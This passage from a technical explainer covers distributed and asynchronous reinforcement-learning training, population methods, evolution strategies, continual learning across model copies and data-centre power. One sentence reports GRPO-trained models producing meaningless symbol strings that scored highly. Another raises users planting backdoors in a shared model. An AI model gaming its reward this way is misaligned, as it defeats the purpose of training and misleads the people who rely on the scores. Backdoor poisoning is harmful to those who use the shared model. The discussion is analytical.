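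With the correction, experience up to eight steps old did little harm, but removing the age limit lowered the score on the harder test by about five points. Without the correction, quality fell noticeably at a limit of four steps. The result at four was worse than at eight or sixteen, which is hard to explain by staleness alone and suggests that standard PPO had become unstable.

In a much larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. They tested PipelineRL's continuous generation against an asynchronous method that generates rollouts in large batches. Both approached similar final scores, but PipelineRL needed less compute. Among the limits they tried on how far the trainer could get ahead of the actors,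 eight steps worked best.

These limits aren't directly comparable because the systems count steps differently. Khatri and colleagues' trainer makes one update per step in the PipelineRL arrangement. INTELLECT-2's trainer made eight updates per step and used rollouts from two steps earlier, so it was 16 updates ahead of the actors' weights at the start of a step and 23 ahead just before the last update. A staleness of two steps in INTELLECT-2 therefore meant older weights than a staleness of eight steps in the study by Khatri and colleagues.

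The age of a rollout's oldest token can also overstate how stale the rollout is. If a rollout takes 30 minutes to write and the trainer makes an update every five minutes, its first tokens come from weights six updates old, but its last tokens come from almost current weights. In PipelineRL, some tokens were about 50 updates old, yet the effective sample size was similar to that of conventional training with eight updates per batch of rollouts.

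Even when actors have the latest weights, they can give a token a noticeably different probability than the trainer does, because the two use different software with small rounding differences. Senghaas and colleagues found that this mismatch could crash a run after several days, so their trainer ignores any token whose importance weight is below 0.5 or above 5. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the final layer more precisely, the predicted ceiling on their model's success rate rose from 52% to 61%. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when they used their complete recipe, so other parts of the method can compensate for some of the mismatch.

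Research on the problem continued in 2026. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) proposes a way to remove the drift between the two programs without trusting the one that generates the rollouts. *SPO++* (2026) cites methods that adjust the limit on each update according to the age of the experience. It also cites several that learn from one rollout per task, so the trainer would not have to wait for a whole group of attempts to finish.

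### INTELLECT-2: actors anywhere

If actors can work with old weights, they don't have to be in the same building as the trainer. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested this in *INTELLECT-2* with a 32-billion-parameter model. Their company, Prime Intellect, ran the trainer on its own cluster, and anyone with suitable hardware could contribute actors. The company started with QwQ-32B, which had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, and trained it further on 285,000 mathematics and coding tasks.

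After each step in the main run, relay servers took an average of 14 minutes to distribute the new weights, at about 590 megabits per second. Collecting enough verified rollouts took roughly another 29 minutes. Together these delays lasted about as long as two of the trainer's 21-minute steps, which is why the team used rollouts from two steps earlier. This let the trainer work almost without interruption, even though many of the connections were far slower than in a data centre.

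Before the main run, the team compared synchronous training with delays of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reward curves were nearly the same at every delay. The test used rollouts of only about 2,000 tokens, so it is weaker evidence about a large model that writes much longer texts.

Open participation also meant that contributors could save effort by cheating, for example by running a smaller model, choosing easy problems, or stopping each answer early. The system assigned problems by a fixed formula that it could check. It also required each actor to submit compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, one for every 32 tokens. A trusted machine recomputed these for a random sample of the rollouts. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, because the machine can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. If a check failed, the system rejected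 the rollouts and expelled the contributor. Producing the fingerprints slowed the actors by only about 1%.

Generation used about 4.5 times as much compute as training. Since training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, much of the difference probably comes from discarded rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share of compute to grow as models attempt harder tasks and succeed less often, which would make distributed training more attractive.

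| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

These small gains are stronger evidence that the system worked than that the method produces better models. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of its goals.

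Training was unstable too. In standard GRPO, the algorithm INTELLECT-2 used, a token in a failed attempt can have an unlimited effect if the new policy gives it a much higher probability than the old one did. The team capped the ratio of the new probability to the old at 4, which removed many of the sudden jumps. In preliminary tests, larger models still became less stable over time, and QwQ-32B did so sooner than a similar model that had undergone less reinforcement learning. These tests don't show how much of the instability came from delay.

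### INTELLECT-3: back to one cluster

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs. The mixture-of-experts model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them per token. In the reinforcement-learning run, 16 servers trained the model and 44 generated rollouts of up to 65,536 tokens. Each step used 4,096 rollouts and took about 25 minutes. Steps took more than twice as long when the generating servers could not receive new weights in the middle of a rollout.

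The model's size is a plausible reason for the return to one cluster. Its weights occupy 212 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them at the speed of INTELLECT-2's connections would take about 48 minutes, almost two training steps, so the actors couldn't receive every new version. The system discarded any rollout that involved more than eight versions of the weights, and a slower broadcast would have used up part of that allowance. The model is also too large for a single consumer GPU, or even a single H200. In addition, checking the model's code required more than 4,000 isolated software environments running at once.

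A distributed run is still possible. Senghaas and colleagues designed the software so that actors could run in several clusters. They also found that with a standard way of coordinating servers, throughput stopped increasing as they added more servers. When they instead ran the servers independently and assigned tasks to them in turn, throughput grew in proportion to the number of servers.

INTELLECT-3 solved 90.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 84.6% for GLM-4.5-Air, which another company developed from the same base model. INTELLECT-3 also went through extensive supervised training on worked examples, so the difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

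### When more actors stop helping

Extra actors fill batches faster, but the trainer has to keep up. Moving more chips to training speeds up the updates, so more of them happen during each rollout. According to Piché and colleagues, doubling the number of chips in PipelineRL without changing the batch size doubles the age of the earliest tokens. At some point, the drop in improvement per rollout outweighs the gain in rollouts per hour.

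Larger batches give additional actors something useful to do without making experience older. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches gave faster progress at first, but large ones eventually reached higher scores. They summarised each training run with the formula

score gain = maximum gain / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute needed for half the maximum gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. With B = 2, a run achieves 50% of the maximum gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 90% at three times. More actors can move a run along this curve sooner, but they raise its ceiling only if they allow a better setting, such as a larger batch or longer rollouts.

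A larger model can raise the performance ceiling much more. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. It surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The comparison leaves out the larger model's greater pretraining compute, but it suggests that gathering more experience is a poor substitute for a capable model.

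Updates also have to run one after another. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400 steps. At INTELLECT-3's 25 minutes per step, that many steps would take 128 days. Adding actors would shorten this only until the longest rollouts, the tools they use or the trainer limited the speed of each step.

These gains matter more overall when developers devote a larger share of compute to reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. But they also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

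### One model that directs many agents

Some developers now train a model to divide a task among several agents, which adds parallel work inside each rollout. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has an orchestrator that breaks up a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies K2.5 as the only industrial system in its survey whose developers explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. These figures describe how large a task the systems can handle in use, not how many agents took part in each training rollout or how much compute the training needed.

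Training could reward an orchestrator for dividing work unnecessarily. Moonshot therefore counts critical steps, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. Suppose an orchestrator takes three steps and starts three sub-agents at once, which take 10, 12 and 15 steps. The total is 40 steps, but the critical path has only 18, the orchestrator's three plus the slowest sub-agent's 15. Adding a fourth sub-agent that takes 15 pointless steps would raise the total to 55 without shortening the critical path, so the orchestrator would gain nothing.

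*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) applies the idea on a much smaller scale. Its orchestrator can make up to four calls at once to tools and other language models, including three with 20 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers trained it for 200 steps on examples of successful runs, then for 50 steps with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Because the other models serve as tools, the training improves how the orchestrator uses them but doesn't improve the models themselves.

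The number of agents in such a system is a poor guide to how many models are learning. Moonshot trained the orchestrator while keeping the sub-agents' weights fixed, at least at first. If a developer instead runs the orchestrator and a hundred sub-agents on the same weights and updates those weights from all the agents' experience, all 101 agents run the same new model after the next update.

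## Populations of agents that learn separately and share the results

Agents that keep their own weights don't have to average them, so they can train with different settings, against different opponents or on different tasks. They can then share a successful agent's weights, a new opponent, or just a score, which can reduce network traffic to almost nothing. But most of the agents in such a population exist only to improve one final agent, which might have learned more if it had been trained on all the chips.

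### Copying the better agent

Every training run has hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the optimiser doesn't adjust. In random search, developers start many runs with different settings and keep only the best one, which throws away the training done in all the others. Random search also finds only fixed values, although the best learning rate often changes during training.

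Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to reuse more of that work. Population-based training, or PBT, repeats this cycle:

1. Each member of the population trains with its own weights and settings.
2. After a minimum number of steps, the software compares the member's recent score with the scores of the others.
3. If the member is in the bottom 20%, the software replaces its weights and settings with those of a random member from the top 20%.
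4. The software multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, and the member continues training.

Members reach the comparison at different times, so none has to wait for the others. The score can be anything the developer can measure, even if it has no gradient. One translation experiment, for example, used BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Task | Members | Without PBT | With PBT |
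|---|---|---|---|
| 3D tasks in DeepMind Lab, relative to human performance | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Four Atari games, relative to human performance | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| Six small StarCraft II tasks, relative to human performance | 30 | 36% | 39% |
| English-to-German translation, BLEU | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation, Inception score | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The baseline for the games was random search with the same number of agents and steps. The translation baseline used settings that researchers had already tuned heavily by hand, which may explain the smaller gain.

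PBT worked best when it copied both weights and settings. Copying weights lets an agent that happens to discover a useful strategy pass it to the rest. Changing the settings during the run also mattered. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents from the start with the settings that PBT had reached by the end, they did worse than agents trained with PBT.

Populations of ten or fewer gave unreliable results because a method that always copies the current leaders can settle on a poor strategy too early. Twenty to 40 members were enough for consistent gains, and larger populations brought diminishing returns. Li, Dalibard and colleagues later divided the work into short trials that a controller distributes across a cluster, and used the system to train a speech generator (*A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, 2019).

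These experiments show that PBT is a better way to use a population than random search, but they don't compare 40 agents with one agent that gets 40 times the compute. For a large language model, training even ten full-sized copies would take ten times as much compute as one run. Developers can instead tune small models and extrapolate to larger ones, as Charles and colleagues did to choose settings for their 4- and 10-billion-parameter models.

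### Training opponents

In a competitive game, other agents can be useful as opponents even if nobody copies their weights. In StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players build and command armies, strategies can form cycles where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. An agent that practises only against its latest version may go around such a cycle without making progress.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of agents, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. DeepMind trained twelve agents in three roles, all starting from networks trained to imitate human players.

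| Role | Agents | Opponents | Return to starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past players it struggles against (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current and past main agents | Each time it adds a copy to the league |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% of the times it adds a copy |

Each agent periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league as a new player, and almost 900 players accumulated this way. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. An exploiter can be useful with one attack that works, even if it plays the rest of the game badly, because the main agents keep facing that attack until they learn to stop it.

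To choose past opponents for a main agent, the system gives each one a weight of

(1 − probability of beating that opponent)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 71% of these games against the hardest opponent and only 1% against the easiest.

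Each of the twelve agents consisted of a trainer and a set of actors, which fetched new weights from the trainer every ten seconds. Each agent ran 16,000 games at once and used 32 TPUs for 44 days, so the whole league used 384 TPUs, three quarters of them for exploiters.

AlphaStar's three main agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league in StarCraft II, and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Training only by imitating human players had put them above 84%. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), no AI had previously reached the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

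Vinyals and colleagues tested the league in shorter runs that used one map and one race. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. The last column measures how hard the league as a whole is to exploit.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
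| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

The main agents in the first row already practised against past players. In a separate test, agents that played only against their latest versions reached nearly the same Elo, 1519, but forgot more. Their lowest win rate against any earlier version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for agents that mixed self-play with past opponents.

The exploiters clearly helped, but they needed their own chips. None of these tests trained a main agent alone with the whole league's compute, so the gain at equal compute is unknown. More self-play would probably be a poor substitute because it wouldn't stop the agent from cycling through the same strategies.

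Reproducing the method takes a lot of compute. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league, with one main agent and four exploiters, that generated experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later gave the exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses.

### Sharing only scores

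Evolution strategies (ES) need far less communication. The system makes many versions of a model by adding a little random noise to its weights, and scores each version on a task. It then moves the original weights towards those of the versions that scored well, and discards all the versions.

With n versions, the update follows the estimate

g = (1 / (nσ)) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

where εᵢ is the random noise for version i, σ sets how large the changes are, and Fᵢ is that version's score. When σ is small, g is on average close to the gradient of the score.

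Suppose a model has one weight, currently 1, and its score is minus the square of that weight. With σ = 0.1 and noise of +1 and −1, the two versions have weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and score −1.21 and −0.81. The estimate is

(−1.21 × 1 + −0.81 × −1) / (2 × 0.1) = −2

which is the true gradient in this case. The system needed only two scores to find it and never ran a backward pass.

The machines don't have to send the noise either. A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so a machine that has every seed can recreate every version's noise. Each machine then needs only the scores to calculate the same update as the others. A thousand scores at four bytes each take up 4 kilobytes, whereas each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier all-reduce example had to send 245 gigabytes per step.

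Tim Salimans and colleagues showed in 2017 that evolution strategies could train neural networks to play games and control simulated bodies about as well as reinforcement learning. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives 10,000 as the population size in this work, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440. Salimans and colleagues needed more experience than reinforcement learning did, and their models had at most a few million weights.

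A large model seems a poor fit for ES, because one score contains very little information about billions of weights. If the score changes linearly with the weights, the gradient estimate from one version has a variance of about d times the squared length of the true gradient, where d is the number of weights. The population would need about d versions to achieve half of the best possible progress per step, according to the gradient noise scale that McCandlish and colleagues used. Thirty versions of a 7-billion-parameter model would achieve about four billionths of the best possible progress per step.

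### Thirty versions of a language model

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless used populations of only 30 to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. Each method evaluated the same number of training examples.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 30 attempts per puzzle | ES |
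|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies (ES) did best on all seven models they tested. In most cases, ES matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many evaluations. They used the same settings for every ES run but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. Poor tuning therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, although they tried only a small grid of settings.

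Qiu and colleagues leave the question open, but they suggest that ES may work with such a small population because language models have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that changes in relatively few directions are enough to adapt them. Noise in the other directions does little harm if it hardly affects the score. The estimate of four billionths assumes that all directions matter equally, so it may be far too pessimistic for a model that only has to learn one narrow skill.

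ES also gave more consistent results than GRPO when training a model to write short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols that earned a high score, unless training included a penalty for changing the model too much. Models trained with ES didn't do this, even without the penalty. But Countdown and writing short answers are both simple tasks, so these results are weak evidence about whether ES could replace reinforcement learning for a general model.

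### A million versions on one GPU

Larger populations are harder to run efficiently on GPUs. A GPU generates text efficiently when it reads the weights once and uses them for hundreds of rollouts. If every rollout comes from a different version of the model, the GPU has to read a different set of weights for each.

Sarkar and colleagues avoided this with EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix from two much smaller matrices. In the simplest case these are just two lists of numbers, a and b, and each weight's noise is the product of one number from each list. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The output of a layer with weights M for input u becomes

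uMᵀ + σ(u·b)aᵀ

The first term takes most of the computation, and the GPU can calculate it for all the versions together. The second term is different for each version but takes little computation. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed of ordinary text generation and was over a hundred times as fast as standard ES for large models and populations. The update isn't limited to simple changes, because it adds together many different pairs of lists. On 16 small reinforcement-learning tasks, EGGROLL did about as well as standard ES on seven, better on seven and worse on two.

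The speed made pretraining possible, at least for a tiny model. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with 8-bit integer weights to predict text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 versions per update, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained with plain SGD on the same amount of text per step. But the ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and developers don't normally train transformers with plain SGD. For pretraining, where the gradient is available and takes little compute to calculate, ES appears to avoid network traffic only by using far more compute.

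EGGROLL does better in reinforcement learning, where the score is often only a pass or fail at the end of a long text. On the same hardware and in the same time, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve 35% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 23% for GRPO. EGGROLL made 618 updates and could generate 1,024 texts at once on the GPU, while GRPO made 915 updates but could generate only 64 texts at once. If each update used one such batch, EGGROLL generated about eleven times as many texts. In a test on school mathematics, where EGGROLL also beat GRPO, the same calculation gives about 24 times as many.

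EGGROLL's advantage therefore came from using less compute per attempt, and it probably learned less from each one. That would be a serious drawback for tasks in which an attempt takes hours or needs real software, real equipment or a person. The choice of model also favoured EGGROLL. Sarkar and colleagues mostly used RWKV, a recurrent model that needs little memory for each text and so leaves more room for parallel versions. With ordinary transformers from the Qwen family, EGGROLL only matched GRPO. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) studies how to improve the method at scale.

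### Hinton's argument about identical copies

All these methods use a population to train for one goal. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, argues that digital models have a much broader advantage, because copies can learn different things and share all of it. He describes thousands of identical agents that train on different datasets and average their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

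The comparison between model copies and people depends on bandwidth. In an interview quoted by CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they share what they have learned. According to the summary site Stellar Moments, he puts a spoken sentence at roughly 100 bits. One exchange would then carry as much information as about ten billion sentences.

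Hinton's description already fits a single synchronous run, in which each copy learns from what all the copies read. DiLoCo extends this sharing to copies that exchange their weight changes only occasionally, which uses some extra compute.

But the bandwidth figure overstates how much information the copies share. Suppose a copy learns from a million tokens of text. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token contains at most 17 bits, so the text contains at most 17 million bits. Another copy with the same starting weights, software and random seeds could calculate the same weight change from that text, so the trillion-bit change can't contain more than 17 million bits of new information.

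The main advantage is that the copies are identical. One copy can train on another's records as if they were its own, whereas a person doesn't gain a colleague's skill by reading the colleague's notes. Exchanging weight changes saves the copies from repeating each other's training, but a developer could also avoid the repetition by sending the records, which are much smaller than the weight changes, to one trainer.

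### Patel's argument about copies at work

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, applied a similar idea to the whole economy. In a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that language models are less useful than they could be because they don't learn on the job. A user can correct a model during a session, but the model loses most of what it learned when the session ends. Solving this problem, known as continual learning, would let copies in different jobs combine what they learn, so that one AI would in effect learn every job at once. Patel thought such a system might quickly become a superintelligence even if algorithms didn't improve any further.

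His conclusion depends on several premises:

1. A model can learn a job from the limited experience that one workplace provides.
2. The developer can combine what copies learn in different jobs without losing much of it.
3. More copies continue to add useful lessons.
4. The computation is affordable.

Patel treated the first premise as an unsolved problem. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. In a reply to the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds of this by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that current models can already learn from feedback through reinforcement learning, but that they learn less from each example than people do and are worse at judging their own work. He added that if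 learning from few examples takes a lot of compute, the rapid jump that Patel describes might not happen.

### When updates from different tasks collide

The second premise can fail in a model with two weights. Suppose one copy learns task A, which requires raising the first weight by 1, and another learns task B, which requires raising the second weight by 1. Averaging their changes raises each weight by only 0.5. If each task's loss is proportional to the square of its weight's distance from the best value, averaging brings back a quarter of the loss that training had removed on each task.

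When 100 copies learn unrelated tasks, the average of their changes contains 1% of the change each task needs, and 98% of the loss remains. Repeating the process from each new average would take about 230 rounds to remove 99% of the loss. Adding the changes instead of averaging them would solve these tasks in one round. But when 100 copies learn the same lesson, adding their changes moves the weights 100 times as far as it should. Real tasks probably share some lessons and not others, so neither averaging nor adding suits all of them.

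Conflict between updates is a worse problem than dilution. If task A requires raising a weight and task B requires lowering it, no single value suits both. The model then has to distinguish the tasks and respond differently to each, which may require changing many other weights. Averaging two finished updates would produce that solution only by chance.

The merging experiments with language models are consistent with this. Averaging helped when Kim and colleagues trained all the copies on the same mathematical text. In Branch-Train-Merge, where each expert trained on a different kind of text, an equal average did worse than one jointly trained model. An average that gave more weight to the relevant experts did better than the joint model, so the experts had learned a lot that equal averaging diluted. They trained separately for half the run, much longer than a deployed copy might train between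 merges.

Merging methods such as TIES are meant to reduce these conflicts. The DiLoCo tests of these methods used replicas that all learned the same task, so they don't show whether merging would reduce conflicts between deployed copies. Keeping the experts separate behind a router, as in Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo, avoids most of the interference, but each new expert makes the model larger, so this approach would be hard to extend to thousands of jobs.

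### Pooling the experience instead

A developer can also collect records of what the copies did and train one model on all of the records together. Each update then draws on many tasks, and training can continue until it finds weights that work for all the tasks, if such weights exist. Reinforcement learning with many actors already works this way. INTELLECT-2, for example, learned from mathematics and coding problems in the same run.

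FlexOlmo provides the closest comparison. At equal compute, a jointly trained model scored well above a model made by averaging the weights of separately trained ones equally, even though the jointly trained model saw only half the text. It was a mixture of experts with more parameters, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the result favours pooling the data over averaging the weights.

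Kokotajlo's forecast *AI 2027* describes a similar arrangement. The developer fine-tunes the model on new data every week and later every day, and more and more of that data comes from real work. This needs no new way to merge weights, but customers have to let the developer collect their records, and the developer has to pay for the central training.

Pooling also has a security problem, whether the copies share records or weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel asks how a developer would stop users from planting a backdoor, a hidden harmful behaviour, in the shared model. INTELLECT-2's checks could confirm that a contributor had run the right model on an assigned problem, but not that a customer's feedback was honest.

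### How often copies would have to synchronise

Network speed wouldn't prevent daily merging. At one bit per weight, a change to a trillion weights takes up 125 gigabytes, and sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 17 minutes. At eight bits per weight, sending it takes a little over two hours.

The amount of learning between merges matters more than the number of days. In the original DiLoCo experiment, copies merged every 500 updates. A copy that updated its weights once an hour would take about three weeks to make that many updates, so merging daily, after 24 updates, would be frequent by comparison.

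But most of those experiments used only a few replicas that all learned from the same kind of text, and the compute penalty rises steeply as replicas are added. Thousands of copies doing unrelated jobs would be much harder to combine. They would at least have to return to common weights regularly, because averaging models that have trained apart for too long can fail completely. The published intervals between synchronizations can't be applied to them with confidence.

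### What has been shown so far

In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development. He described models that pass lessons between sessions in text files, which he considers inadequate for many skills. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with him that the lack of continual learning is a major limitation, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel acknowledged that combining weights updated separately for many users may be harder than updating the weights for one user, but he expects developers to solve this problem.

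The systems of 2025 and 2026 described so far show only that, on tasks a program can score, many copies can gather experience at once and one trainer can learn from all of it. An AI that learns hundreds of different jobs from ordinary use and combines what it learned without loss is still a conjecture.

Even if the method worked, each additional copy might contribute less. In another essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel wrote that learning might follow a power law in the number of deployed copies. Going from a thousand copies to ten thousand might then help only as much as going from a hundred to a thousand. A reader replied that in fields such as research, even the billionth copy could encounter something important that all the others had missed. Both are guesses, but the reader's is more plausible for varied work than for routine jobs, where copies soon see the same problems again.

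Copies also take more compute to run once their weights differ. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 conversations use the same weights at once. A customer with a private set of weights and one conversation might need over a hundred times as much compute per answer. EGGROLL's results suggest a way around this. A GPU ran many versions at up to 91% of normal speed when each differed from the shared weights by a small, structured change. A copy could store what it learns about one customer in such a change, as long as learning it doesn't require altering the whole model.

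## Power, networks and the size of the runs so far

A training run can use only as many chips as the developer can supply with electricity. As runs grow, the developer can put all the chips at one giant site, spread them over several large sites joined by its own optical fibre, or connect many small sites over the ordinary internet. Companies have built giant sites and begun to connect them. Training over the internet also works, but the largest such run to produce a finished model by March 2026 used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a leading model from 2025.

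### One giant site

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was probably Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power available to its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts. Cooling and other losses typically add about 20% for a company like Amazon, which would bring the total to roughly 1,240 megawatts. The next largest sites are Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts for computing equipment, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

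Epoch AI infers some of these numbers from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and it expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is only 10%, so the ranking of the two could easily be wrong.

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute of the largest training runs had been growing faster, at about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, runs would outgrow sites by about 50% a year. Developers could make up the difference for a while by training for longer or devoting more of a site to one run. After that they would have to combine sites.

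Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, should reach 2.263 gigawatts in 2028, and New Carlisle should reach 1.925 gigawatts the same year. Both are far below the 10 gigawatts that training clusters might need by the end of the decade if earlier trends continue. Crusoe, a data centre developer, has said that a site it is building in Wyoming could eventually grow from 1.8 gigawatts to 10.

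Epoch AI lists several reasons why that much power is hard to get in one place in the United States. Requests to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. The country's highest-capacity transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Developers can generate their own electricity, but at the time of writing Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than a gigawatt off the grid.

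### Twenty-three power plants on a ring

Epoch AI's hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP gets around these limits by using many sites at once. Epoch's researchers chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that stand idle for much of the year. Each has about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, for a total of 10 gigawatts. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could over a year because it runs only when local demand peaks.

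A developer would build a data centre near each plant and connect the data centres in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Every site would hold copies of the model and process a share of each batch in proportion to its chips. Tensor and pipeline parallelism would be used only within each site, so only gradients would cross the long links, once per step.

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token. Its gradients, at two bytes per parameter, come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A ring all-reduce makes each site send nearly twice that amount. The sites can send half of it clockwise and half anticlockwise, so each link carries about 1.15 petabits in each direction. With a link of 6 petabits per second, the exchange takes

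1.15 / 6 ≈ 0.19 seconds

Light takes 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of fibre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. In total, the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of a 4.8-second step. This is the worst case, in which the chips are idle during the exchange.

A link of 6 petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it would cost little compared with everything else the developer has to buy.

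| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 4,800 km of underground fibre | $290 million |
| Optical switches at 23 sites | $120 million |
| Data centre buildings and equipment | $90 billion |
| Racks of GPUs | $150 billion |

The network accounts for less than 0.2% of the total cost, which weakens the case for infrequent synchronisation between one company's own sites. Replicas that exchanged updates every 100 steps would need much less network capacity, but this would save the developer at most $410 million. A compute penalty of 1% would waste $2.4 billion worth of buildings and chips. Independent replicas might still be worth having because they tolerate failures better.

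For the same reason, a developer would probably buy more capacity than Epoch AI proposes. Doubling the proposed capacity would require more fibre in the same trench and twice as many switches, and would cost about $150 million. If the chips did sit idle during every exchange, the doubling would save about 2% of their time, worth nearly $5 billion.

The design is a feasibility study, and Epoch AI doubts that these plants could spare so much power. Long links between sites would add points of failure, and the developer would need construction permits from many states. A single site is also less risky if training methods change, because it can use any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that only work in one place.

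Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites for as long as they can find the power. It predicted individual sites of up to about a gigawatt and, for clusters above 10 gigawatts, networks of sites with up to a few gigawatts each. New Carlisle has already passed a gigawatt, and the plans for 2028 exceed two gigawatts. Single sites have therefore grown at least as large as Epoch AI expected.

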